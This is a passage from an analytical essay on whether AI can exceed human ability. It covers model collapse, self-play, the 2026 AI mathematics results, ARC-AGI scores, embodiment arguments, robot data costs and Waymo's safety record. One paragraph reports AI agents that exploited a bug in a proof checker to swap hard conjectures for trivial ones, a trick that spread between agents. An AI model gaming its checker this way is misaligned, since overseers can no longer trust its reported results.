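In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* that made many people doubt the idea. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements for those articles, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation model collapse.

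Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 documents, the probability that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, the fact is missing from the next model's training data and from that of every model after it. Each generation loses more of the rare material and adds its own mistakes.

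Shumailov's team threw away the old data at every step, which no developer has a reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens if each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models have written. In a simple statistical model, with E₁ as the error of the first generation, the error after n generations is

- n · E₁ if new data replaces old data
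- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) · E₁ if new data adds to old data

After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. But the proof shows only that things need not get much worse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In their mathematical model, adding more data eventually stops helping if even 1% of the data is synthetic and differs systematically from real data.

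The two results are compatible. A model that trains on its own writing gets no new information unless something outside the model sorts good output from bad. Suppose a model solves a type of problem one time in a hundred, and a checker can recognise the correct solutions. Training the next model on only those solutions teaches it something that its predecessor could rarely do. In 2024 Epoch AI found reliable gains from synthetic data only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. Patel and Han say that the leading companies now use synthetic data widely, but leave open how far it can replace human text.

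### Whether imitation stops at the human level

One argument is that a machine that learns to write what people would write should end up about as good as people, just as a student who copies a teacher perfectly ends up as good as the teacher. This argument treats the model as a copy of a person, but pretraining rewards it for predicting text, which is a different task.

Let p be the true probability of each possible continuation of a text and q the probability that the model gives it. The model's average error, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is

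H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second is a penalty that is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore matches the process that produced the text, which includes more than any single writer's abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting people can be harder than being one of them, using examples like the following two. Someone can write "10,403 = 101 × 103" by starting with the two primes and multiplying them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise 10,403 to predict what comes next. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in a laboratory, so a model that predicted it perfectly would have to know the result of the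 experiment, which the scientists didn't know until they ran it.

Prediction also averages out mistakes that people make at random, though not the ones they share. Suppose each of a thousand mediocre chess players has a 40% chance of finding the best move in some position, and otherwise makes one of three different errors with equal probability. The best predictor assigns 40% to the right move and 20% to each error, so a program that always plays the most likely move gets the position right every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on the games of weak players. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 could outplay everyone in their training data, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 could not.

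Predicting human text perfectly would take more than human ability, but a real model may not get close to that. Being able to factorise large numbers would improve its predictions in only a tiny share of sentences, so training does little to develop that ability. A model that has learned more than people know may also not use what it has learned. Asked to prove an unsolved conjecture, a pure predictor would most likely produce the flawed attempt that a person would write.

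In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the later stages of development as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. If he is right, the limit on a model's capability depends on how much it can improve on its first answer once developers stop rewarding it for sounding like people.

### Learning without human examples

Go gave the first clear test. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by imitating strong human players. Google DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with the rules and random play. It learned as follows:

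1. A neural network looks at a position, gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these guesses to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays against itself, recording what the search chose and who won.
4. The network trains to predict both, which makes its first guesses better and the next search stronger.

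The network is still imitating, but it imitates an improved version of itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. The same team had trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaZero, a more general program trained in the same way, then surpassed the best chess and shogi programs.

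None of these programs paused at the human level, and neither had older chess programs. Chess programs improved for decades before one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and they kept improving afterwards. The best are now several hundred rating points above any human in history. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, ranked above 84% of human players after learning only from human games, and above 99.8% after it had also trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. Imitation alone does seem to reach a limit somewhere within the human range, and reinforcement learning goes beyond it.

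Games suit this method unusually well because their rules provide a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. A similar method can train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it any worked examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

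The method fails where answers are hard to check, as in most management or literary work, or where a model can satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents.

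Programs that learn only from their own games have another weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. The new program won by setting up a strange pattern of encircled stones that KataGo had rarely met in its own games. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the trick and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman only in the kinds of position that came up in its practice games.

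### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the ceiling outside games, because a system cannot imitate a proof that no one has written. In mid-2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put them at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge considers that assessment obsolete by May. In summer 2026 The Decoder reported that AI had not solved any problems in the two hardest categories of a list that Epoch AI keeps.

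On 19 July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations that Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. In September OpenAI's agents found a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that breaks down in finite time. On 6 October OpenAI released work on 372 open problems at once, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In little more than a year, AI had gone from matching gifted teenagers to settling questions that no mathematician had been able to answer.

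These results rule out the simplest version of the ceiling argument, at least for tasks with checkable answers, but they don't suggest that the machines can solve every problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted, at an average of three hours of ordinary computing per result. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. More than nine in ten attempts therefore produced nothing OpenAI thought worth releasing.

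A subtler version of the argument survives, which is that machines may be extremely good at combining ideas people have already had. The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find that a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, appeared in two of the 372 solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says that the two problems could hardly be further apart. But he introduces the story by saying that human mathematicians also have only a few tricks that they reuse.

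The Navier–Stokes result built on a long history of human work. Konstantin Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter, that 10,000 agents found it, and that a dispute followed over who deserved the credit. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started the research programme that led to it, and other mathematicians announced progress on that programme hours before OpenAI's announcement. One reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that choosing the right path is the hard part of research, and that people had already found it. Another pointed out that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had introduced techniques that proved useful elsewhere.

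Aaronson expects no direct practical use for the 372 results he discusses in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), but he thinks they contain plenty of clever new ideas that mathematicians could build on once they understood them. If he is right, the difference between combining and inventing is smaller than the sceptics suggest. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI sees a different gap, telling The Washington Post that the models don't understand why a problem is worth solving and "don't have broader agendas".

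### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind gives a reason to think that combination is all a computer can do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) summarizes his framework. A chip goes through a series of voltages, but it counts as adding numbers only if someone decides which voltages stand for which digits, what is input and what is output. Lerchner calls whoever decides this a mapmaker, and holds that a mapmaker has to be an active living agent. On his view, computation is therefore always a description that an agent gives of a physical process.

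Lerchner concludes from this that a system that only computes cannot form new basic concepts, a limit that he, Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Forming a concept such as force requires a new mapping from the physical world to symbols. The system can rearrange the symbols it receives, but it cannot create that mapping. AI trained on human writing would then be limited to concepts that people have already formed, and would surpass us only in speed and memory.

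They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to what people knew before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text from Newton's time would probably fail to arrive at relativity, but so would any person with the same reading. Two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and experiments separate Newton from Einstein. The thought experiment removes all of these at once, so a failure would not show which one the model needed. A fairer test would let the system make measurements and run experiments. Hassabis's proposal to stop the training data in 1910 is closer to fair, because Einstein had most of what he needed by then. However, little text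 survives from before that date, and few people would expect a model to learn much from it.

The first part of Lerchner's argument is a respectable position in the philosophy of mind, but it is about what a computation means, while a limit on discovery has to be about what a machine does. A robot's motors turn the same way whether or not anyone interprets its voltages as numbers. If a machine's internal states come to track a regularity that nobody had noticed, and the machine uses it to make better predictions, people can learn the concept from the machine regardless of who counts as the mapmaker.

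Something like this has happened in chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero's internal states for patterns that matter to its play but do not occur in human games. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. The pieces and rules of chess are given in advance, so this falls well short of discovering force. Still, AlphaZero learned something useful from its own play that experts could then learn from it.

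Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and suggest that learning through interaction with the world might remove it. They add that even if it limits single systems, large groups of them might still exceed the human level. The barrier therefore supports at most a claim about the limits of one method, training on human writing alone. The strongest evidence for it would be many years in which AI systems solve the problems people set but never introduce a concept that people adopt.

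### Learning from few examples

Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 876 million words in 20 years. Llama 3 trained on about 12 trillion words, nearly 14,000 times as many. This difference matters little where text is plentiful, because a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes, but it matters a great deal for skills that leave few records, such as negotiating in private.

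The comparison is somewhat biased against machines because evolution prepared human brains for learning, and children take in far more through their eyes and ears than through words. Pretraining may be more like evolution and childhood combined than like reading books. It would be fairer to compare how quickly a trained model and a person learn something new.

Chollet made that question the basis of his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

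(skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two students get the same mark, but one needed ten practice questions and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A machine can therefore be very skilled but have little intelligence if its skill comes from a great deal of experience.

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on a harder version, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two ordinary people. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without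 instructions. Players have to discover the goal by trying things, and a perfect score requires a system to finish every game as efficiently as people do. At launch, humans could solve all the games, and the best AI systems scored under 1%.

Eight months later the gap had mostly closed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, both verified by ARC Prize. The perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

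The setup is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A developer who adapts it to a particular model may only be removing an obstacle, as when an examiner gives a short-sighted student a front seat, but may also be adding knowledge about how to play. Chollet's formula counts such knowledge as prior knowledge, so the 100% is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it looks, and the fair comparison is between the two standard scores.

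Even those do not settle how efficiently the models learn. Once a test is public, developers can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and that practice also belongs in the bottom half of the formula. The companies don't say how much of this training they did. The scores do show that models can now master unfamiliar small games about as quickly as people, however they acquired that ability. The example that sceptics relied on in 2025 therefore no longer supports the claim that machines cannot learn from a few examples.

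### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, treat all three worries as reasons to change the source of the data. They argue that human data is approaching its limits and that the most valuable discoveries lie beyond it. In their view, future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Rewards should come from measurements of the world, such as a user's sleep or a student's exam results, because a system that pleases human judges cannot learn ideas that the judges fail to recognise as good. Their early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

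AlphaProof, however, had a checker that gave immediate feedback. A system that advises people on sleep gets useful feedback within days, but one that advises them on preventing heart disease has to wait as long as a long-term drug trial would, and by then many other things will have affected the patient. Physical skills add another problem, because experience has to be collected with robots.

Villalobos and colleagues also expect that AI will need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. The need for so many examples thus supports the claim that machine capability will be uneven across subjects. Machines will probably pull furthest ahead in subjects where they can generate and check their own practice examples, and human records will matter longest where real-world results come slowly.

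## The need for a body and for physical experience

People learn a great deal by moving around and handling things, which a model trained on text never does. Sceptics often confuse two arguments that start from this fact. One is that thinking depends on having a body, so a machine without one cannot properly understand anything, even a joke or a legal contract. The other is that a machine may think well without a body, but general ability includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, which is much harder for machines to learn. The two arguments need different evidence. For example, a chatbot's inability to fold a towel does not show that it misunderstands contracts.

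### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case that intelligence needs a body, beginning with his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time were trying to write down what people know as facts and rules. Dreyfus thought that most human ability was "skilled coping", which does not work by applying facts and rules. A learner driver may follow a rule to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, at a different speed on a hill or with a heavy load.

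A programmer could add rules for hills and loads, but each new rule has exceptions of its own. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they have a background of know-how that tells them what matters in a situation. Even knowing what a chair is involves knowing how to sit, what it is like to be tired, and when it is rude to sit down. His argument was roughly this:

1. Everyday intelligence rests on know-how that nobody can write down as facts and rules.
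2. People acquire this know-how by living in the world with a human body.
3. A computer can use only the facts and rules that programmers give it.
4. No computer will therefore have everyday intelligence.

The first premise has held up well, since decades of work on hand-written databases of common sense produced little of it. The third has held up less well, because the programmers of a neural network write rules for multiplying and adjusting numbers but none about gears or chairs, and the network learns its skills from examples. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that neural networks avoid the problem of writing rules. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the human brain's structure, along with human needs and a human body.

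Chatbots are evidence against that prediction about learning. They deal sensibly with hints, manners and unstated assumptions in conversation, although they have no physical experience of things like tiredness or sitting in a chair.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to work out which of one's many beliefs a new event affects. Moving a cup changes where the coffee is but not the colour of the walls, and nobody has time to check every belief. Solving the problem exactly is intractable in general. But as Guerzhoy observes, Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so a machine need not do so either.

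### Perception and action

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further than Dreyfus in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which founded the enactive approach to the mind. They denied that a mind works by building an inner picture of a world that is already there. On their view, perceiving is something a creature does, and its body and actions help determine the world it perceives. Pigeons, for example, have more types of colour receptor than people and probably see colours that people cannot imagine.

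One of their examples is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in the light in pairs for a few hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness that moved a basket carrying the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The walking kittens developed normally, while the carried kittens bumped into objects and failed to avoid steep drops.

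The experiment shows that kittens need to act to learn to see, but not that every learner does. In 2025 Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, which it could only watch, like the kittens in the baskets. Researchers gave it 62 hours of recordings of robots at work. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Watching had taught it most of what it had to know, although it still needed some experience of which commands cause which movements.

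Other results from that year favour the enactive side. Meta's IntPhys 2 test uses short videos in which an object may do something impossible, such as vanish behind a screen. People spotted the impossible videos almost every time, while most models did no better than chance. Models have improved a lot on other tests since then, so that result may be out of date.

### The octopus and the dictionary

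The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more symbols they don't understand, and nothing connects a symbol to a thing. Harnad proposed grounding some words in the senses and building others from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can then recognise a zebra at first sight.

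Bender and Koller applied this worry to language models in a 2020 paper. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the person at the other end writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has no idea what to suggest.

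Guerzhoy finds two arguments in Bender and Koller's paper. The first, which he classifies as a claim about learning, concerns whether a system can learn a good enough model of the world from text. The second is that training on text alone cannot lead to meaning even in principle, whatever answers the system gives. Only the first implies a limit on what machines can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works, and Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about learning too. Large neural networks can in principle represent such a model, so the doubt is whether they can learn it from text.

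The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes carpentry manuals and accounts of bear attacks. People also learn from words about things they can't perceive, as when someone blind from birth knows that orange is more like red than like blue. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal states of Llama 2, which was trained only on text.

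In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested what language models fail to learn from text. They compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words on scales such as how pleasant the thing is, how much it involves hearing, and how much it involves the feet. The models' ratings were close to people's for qualities that have little to do with the senses, less close for sensory qualities, and least close for bodily movement. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on visual qualities.

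Robot research also tests whether machines need physical experience. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes how developers now build robot controllers on top of models that have already learned from text and pictures. For example, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) starts from the model Qwen3-VL. Text and pictures evidently teach a model something about the physical world, or this approach would be pointless. But they evidently do not teach everything, because developers still have to add recordings of robots.

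### What counts as a body

Sceptics disagree about what a machine would need to have a body. Harnad asks for a link between words and things, which a camera might supply. The kittens needed to act and observe the results. A language model does this when it runs a program and reads the error message, as did the models that learned to play unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. A simulated environment can supply such feedback without a physical body. Dreyfus wanted something closer to a human life, with needs and things at stake.

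If cameras, tools and simulations can provide the physical experience that intelligence is said to require, engineers can supply them, and the argument is advice on how to build AI rather than a limit on it. If intelligence requires a living human body, the argument's defenders have to explain how systems without one came to hold conversations and prove theorems. They can reply that the systems' understanding comes from the people who wrote the training text. That may be true, but it doesn't show a limit on what the systems can do with that understanding.

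The claim that thinking needs a body therefore supports at most a conclusion about method, which is that text alone leaves gaps in what a model knows about sensation and movement. Developers no longer rely on text alone.

### Moravec's paradox

The argument about physical work is much better supported. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

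He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the brain's machinery for these tasks extremely efficient. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. Reasoning therefore feels harder to us than walking, but our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what will be hard for a computer.

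The explanation is plausible but does not predict the order of events well. Recognising objects by sight is one of the oldest skills, yet neural networks became good at it in the 2010s, years before any machine proved an important new theorem. Those networks learned from millions of labelled photographs, but nobody had made a comparable record of how hands move and how hard fingers press. A shortage of data therefore explains the delay in robotics at least as well as the age of the skill does, and people can collect more data.

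### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern AI model. Reading the 12 trillion words that trained Llama 3 would take a similar time, about 91,000 years at 250 words a minute without sleep.

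Robots need a different kind of data, which pairs video with the exact commands that moved the robot's joints. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many teams of people and robots had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, he calculated, matching the data behind ChatGPT would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg does not expect it to take that long, because the rate can change. If collectors gathered one year of data in the first year and twice as much each year as the year before, their total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. If they gathered ten times as much each year as the year before, it would pass that mark in the sixth. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or about 11 years. If those recordings are comparable to the ones Goldberg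 counted, the gap shrank more than tenfold in a year.

The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but nobody knows whether that is true. A robot that starts from a model trained on text and pictures may need much less. It may need more if the variety of objects and surfaces matters more than the number of hours.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on cheaper hardware, argues in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that cost will limit robots. He accepts that they improve with more data, much as language models do, but thinks data from the physical world are too expensive to collect.

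A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. If an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, collecting that much data would cost roughly $44 billion. Most robot companies could not come close to affording this, but the largest technology companies spend several times as much on data centres in a single year. The cost would be prohibitive only if robots needed many times more data than this, or if nobody found a cheaper way to get it.

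### Cheaper sources of data

The expensive method in this estimate is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records every movement. Researchers are trying several alternatives.

Simulation costs almost nothing per hour. Goldberg reports that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for robots that handle things. Grasping depends on friction and on tiny changes in shape where a finger meets an object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. As a result, robots that succeed in simulation often fail with real objects.

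Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of people, but he considered it unreliable for teaching robots because a flat picture does not show precisely how fingers move in three dimensions. He did not expect a solution to this problem in the foreseeable future.

A year later, the robot company Figure had evidence that video could help a great deal. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, describes Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. At $20 an hour, that would buy about 5,700 years of footage. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5, a model trained on footage collected this way, on humanoid robots in homes they had never entered. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of their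 trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a version without the film training.

*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes 420 robot trials that Figure ran in 30 homes around San Francisco, of which 237 succeeded. Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand, made no adjustments for them, and ran the evaluation blind. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

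The comparison between 56% and 9% is the most useful part of the result because the hardware and the task-specific training were the same in both cases. It shows that robots can learn much of what they need from recordings of people, which are far cheaper than recordings of robots. But the test covered only three chores, and the robots were slow. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), one took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

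Robots can also collect data while they work, and a company can pool the data from its whole fleet. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. The machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, and that data helped the company teach them a different skill, stacking. Goldberg recommends combining learned models with traditional engineering, such as geometric planning of the arm's path, to make robots good enough to put to work in the first place.

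### How well robots worked in 2026

Other results from 2026 are higher than Figure's, mostly because the tests were easier. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9% with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, on six tasks the robot had already seen demonstrated. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, robot controllers are usually less sensitive to lighting and background than to the position of the camera and the starting positions of the robot and the objects, so the new lighting and backgrounds were among the milder changes.

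New combinations of skills are harder for robots than tasks they have trained on. In *World Dreamer v5-lite*, a model tested on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, succeeded at 80.8% of simple tasks it had trained on, 60.0% of multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 30.6% of multi-step tasks it had not. Part of the drop occurs because errors compound over multiple steps. A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in a row only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time.

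Robots also show signs of more flexible learning. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that recombines skills from different tasks, for example to use a kitchen appliance it has not encountered before. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which nobody had collected any folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts when steering that robot. But almost any adult folding by hand would succeed every time, so this comparison understates the gap between robots and people.

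Current robots can do many household tasks some of the time. A success rate of 56% would be good for proving difficult conjectures, because a failed proof does little harm, but a robot that failed at nearly half its chores would be of little use in a home.

### Waymo and rare situations

Driving is a physical skill that some machines now perform reliably enough for daily use. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the company's own figures, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries per mile than human drivers on comparable roads (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77).

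Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, counted crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 such crashes in almost 50 million Waymo miles, and 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.3 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't show how safely the cars drive there.

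In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. After similar incidents in California in May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

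On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that one of the cars had also tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November it was still working on a fix. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

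A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still repeat mistakes of this kind. If some odd situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year meets it once a decade. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would meet it about 2,700 times, and if they handled it badly one time in 20, they would make about 135 mistakes. The average injury rate would hardly change, because most of those mistakes would hurt nobody.

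People handle closed lanes and hand-directed traffic by understanding what a row of cones or a police officer's gesture is for. Waymo's cars sometimes fail to handle these situations, and fixing one case does not reliably fix the next. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes an investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed an update meant to prevent them. However, human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass school buses, and these counts do not show whether Waymo's cars do so more often per mile.

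Waymo's cars already injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, which counts against the view that physical skills are out of reach for machines. But more data helps less as the remaining failures become rarer. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove for ten hours a day, the fleet would gather about five years of driving experience every day, but almost all of it would be in ordinary traffic. Simulation can supply more of the rare cases, though engineers have to think of them first. Simulation also suits driving better than grasping, because driving means avoiding contact with objects. For now, remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck.

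### What "general" includes

The importance of the argument about physical work depends on how a forecaster defines general AI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence by cognitive tasks. By that standard, a machine that could diagnose a faulty boiler from a photograph and explain how to fix it would pass, even if no robot could do the repair. The shortage of robot data would delay such a machine only where progress in thinking depends on physical work, as in laboratory science.

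OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether this includes plumbing and nursing depends on how much of the economy "most" covers and on whether one system has to do the work. Dettmers explicitly includes physical tasks, which is one reason he is so sceptical.

If a general machine must also do what people do with their hands, no system in 2026 was close to being one. The argument supports the claim that building such a machine is expensive and could remain so for many years, but not that it is impossible. Goldberg, who has done much to publicise the data gap, expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, but is not sure investors will wait long enough.

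## Energy use and the physical limits of computing hardware

Even a machine that does no physical work needs chips and electricity, and some sceptics expect these to run short before machines match people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind that runs AI models draws 700 watts or more, and a large model needs many of them.

### How much computing a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do everything a brain does in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds or multiplies two numbers.

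His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
- Modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

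Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from a machine that does part of the brain's job. A neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10⁹ operations per image. People recognise about ten images a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If people use 1% of the visual cortex for this (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain), and the network would need 100 times more computing to match them, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his figures for these assumptions "very made-up".

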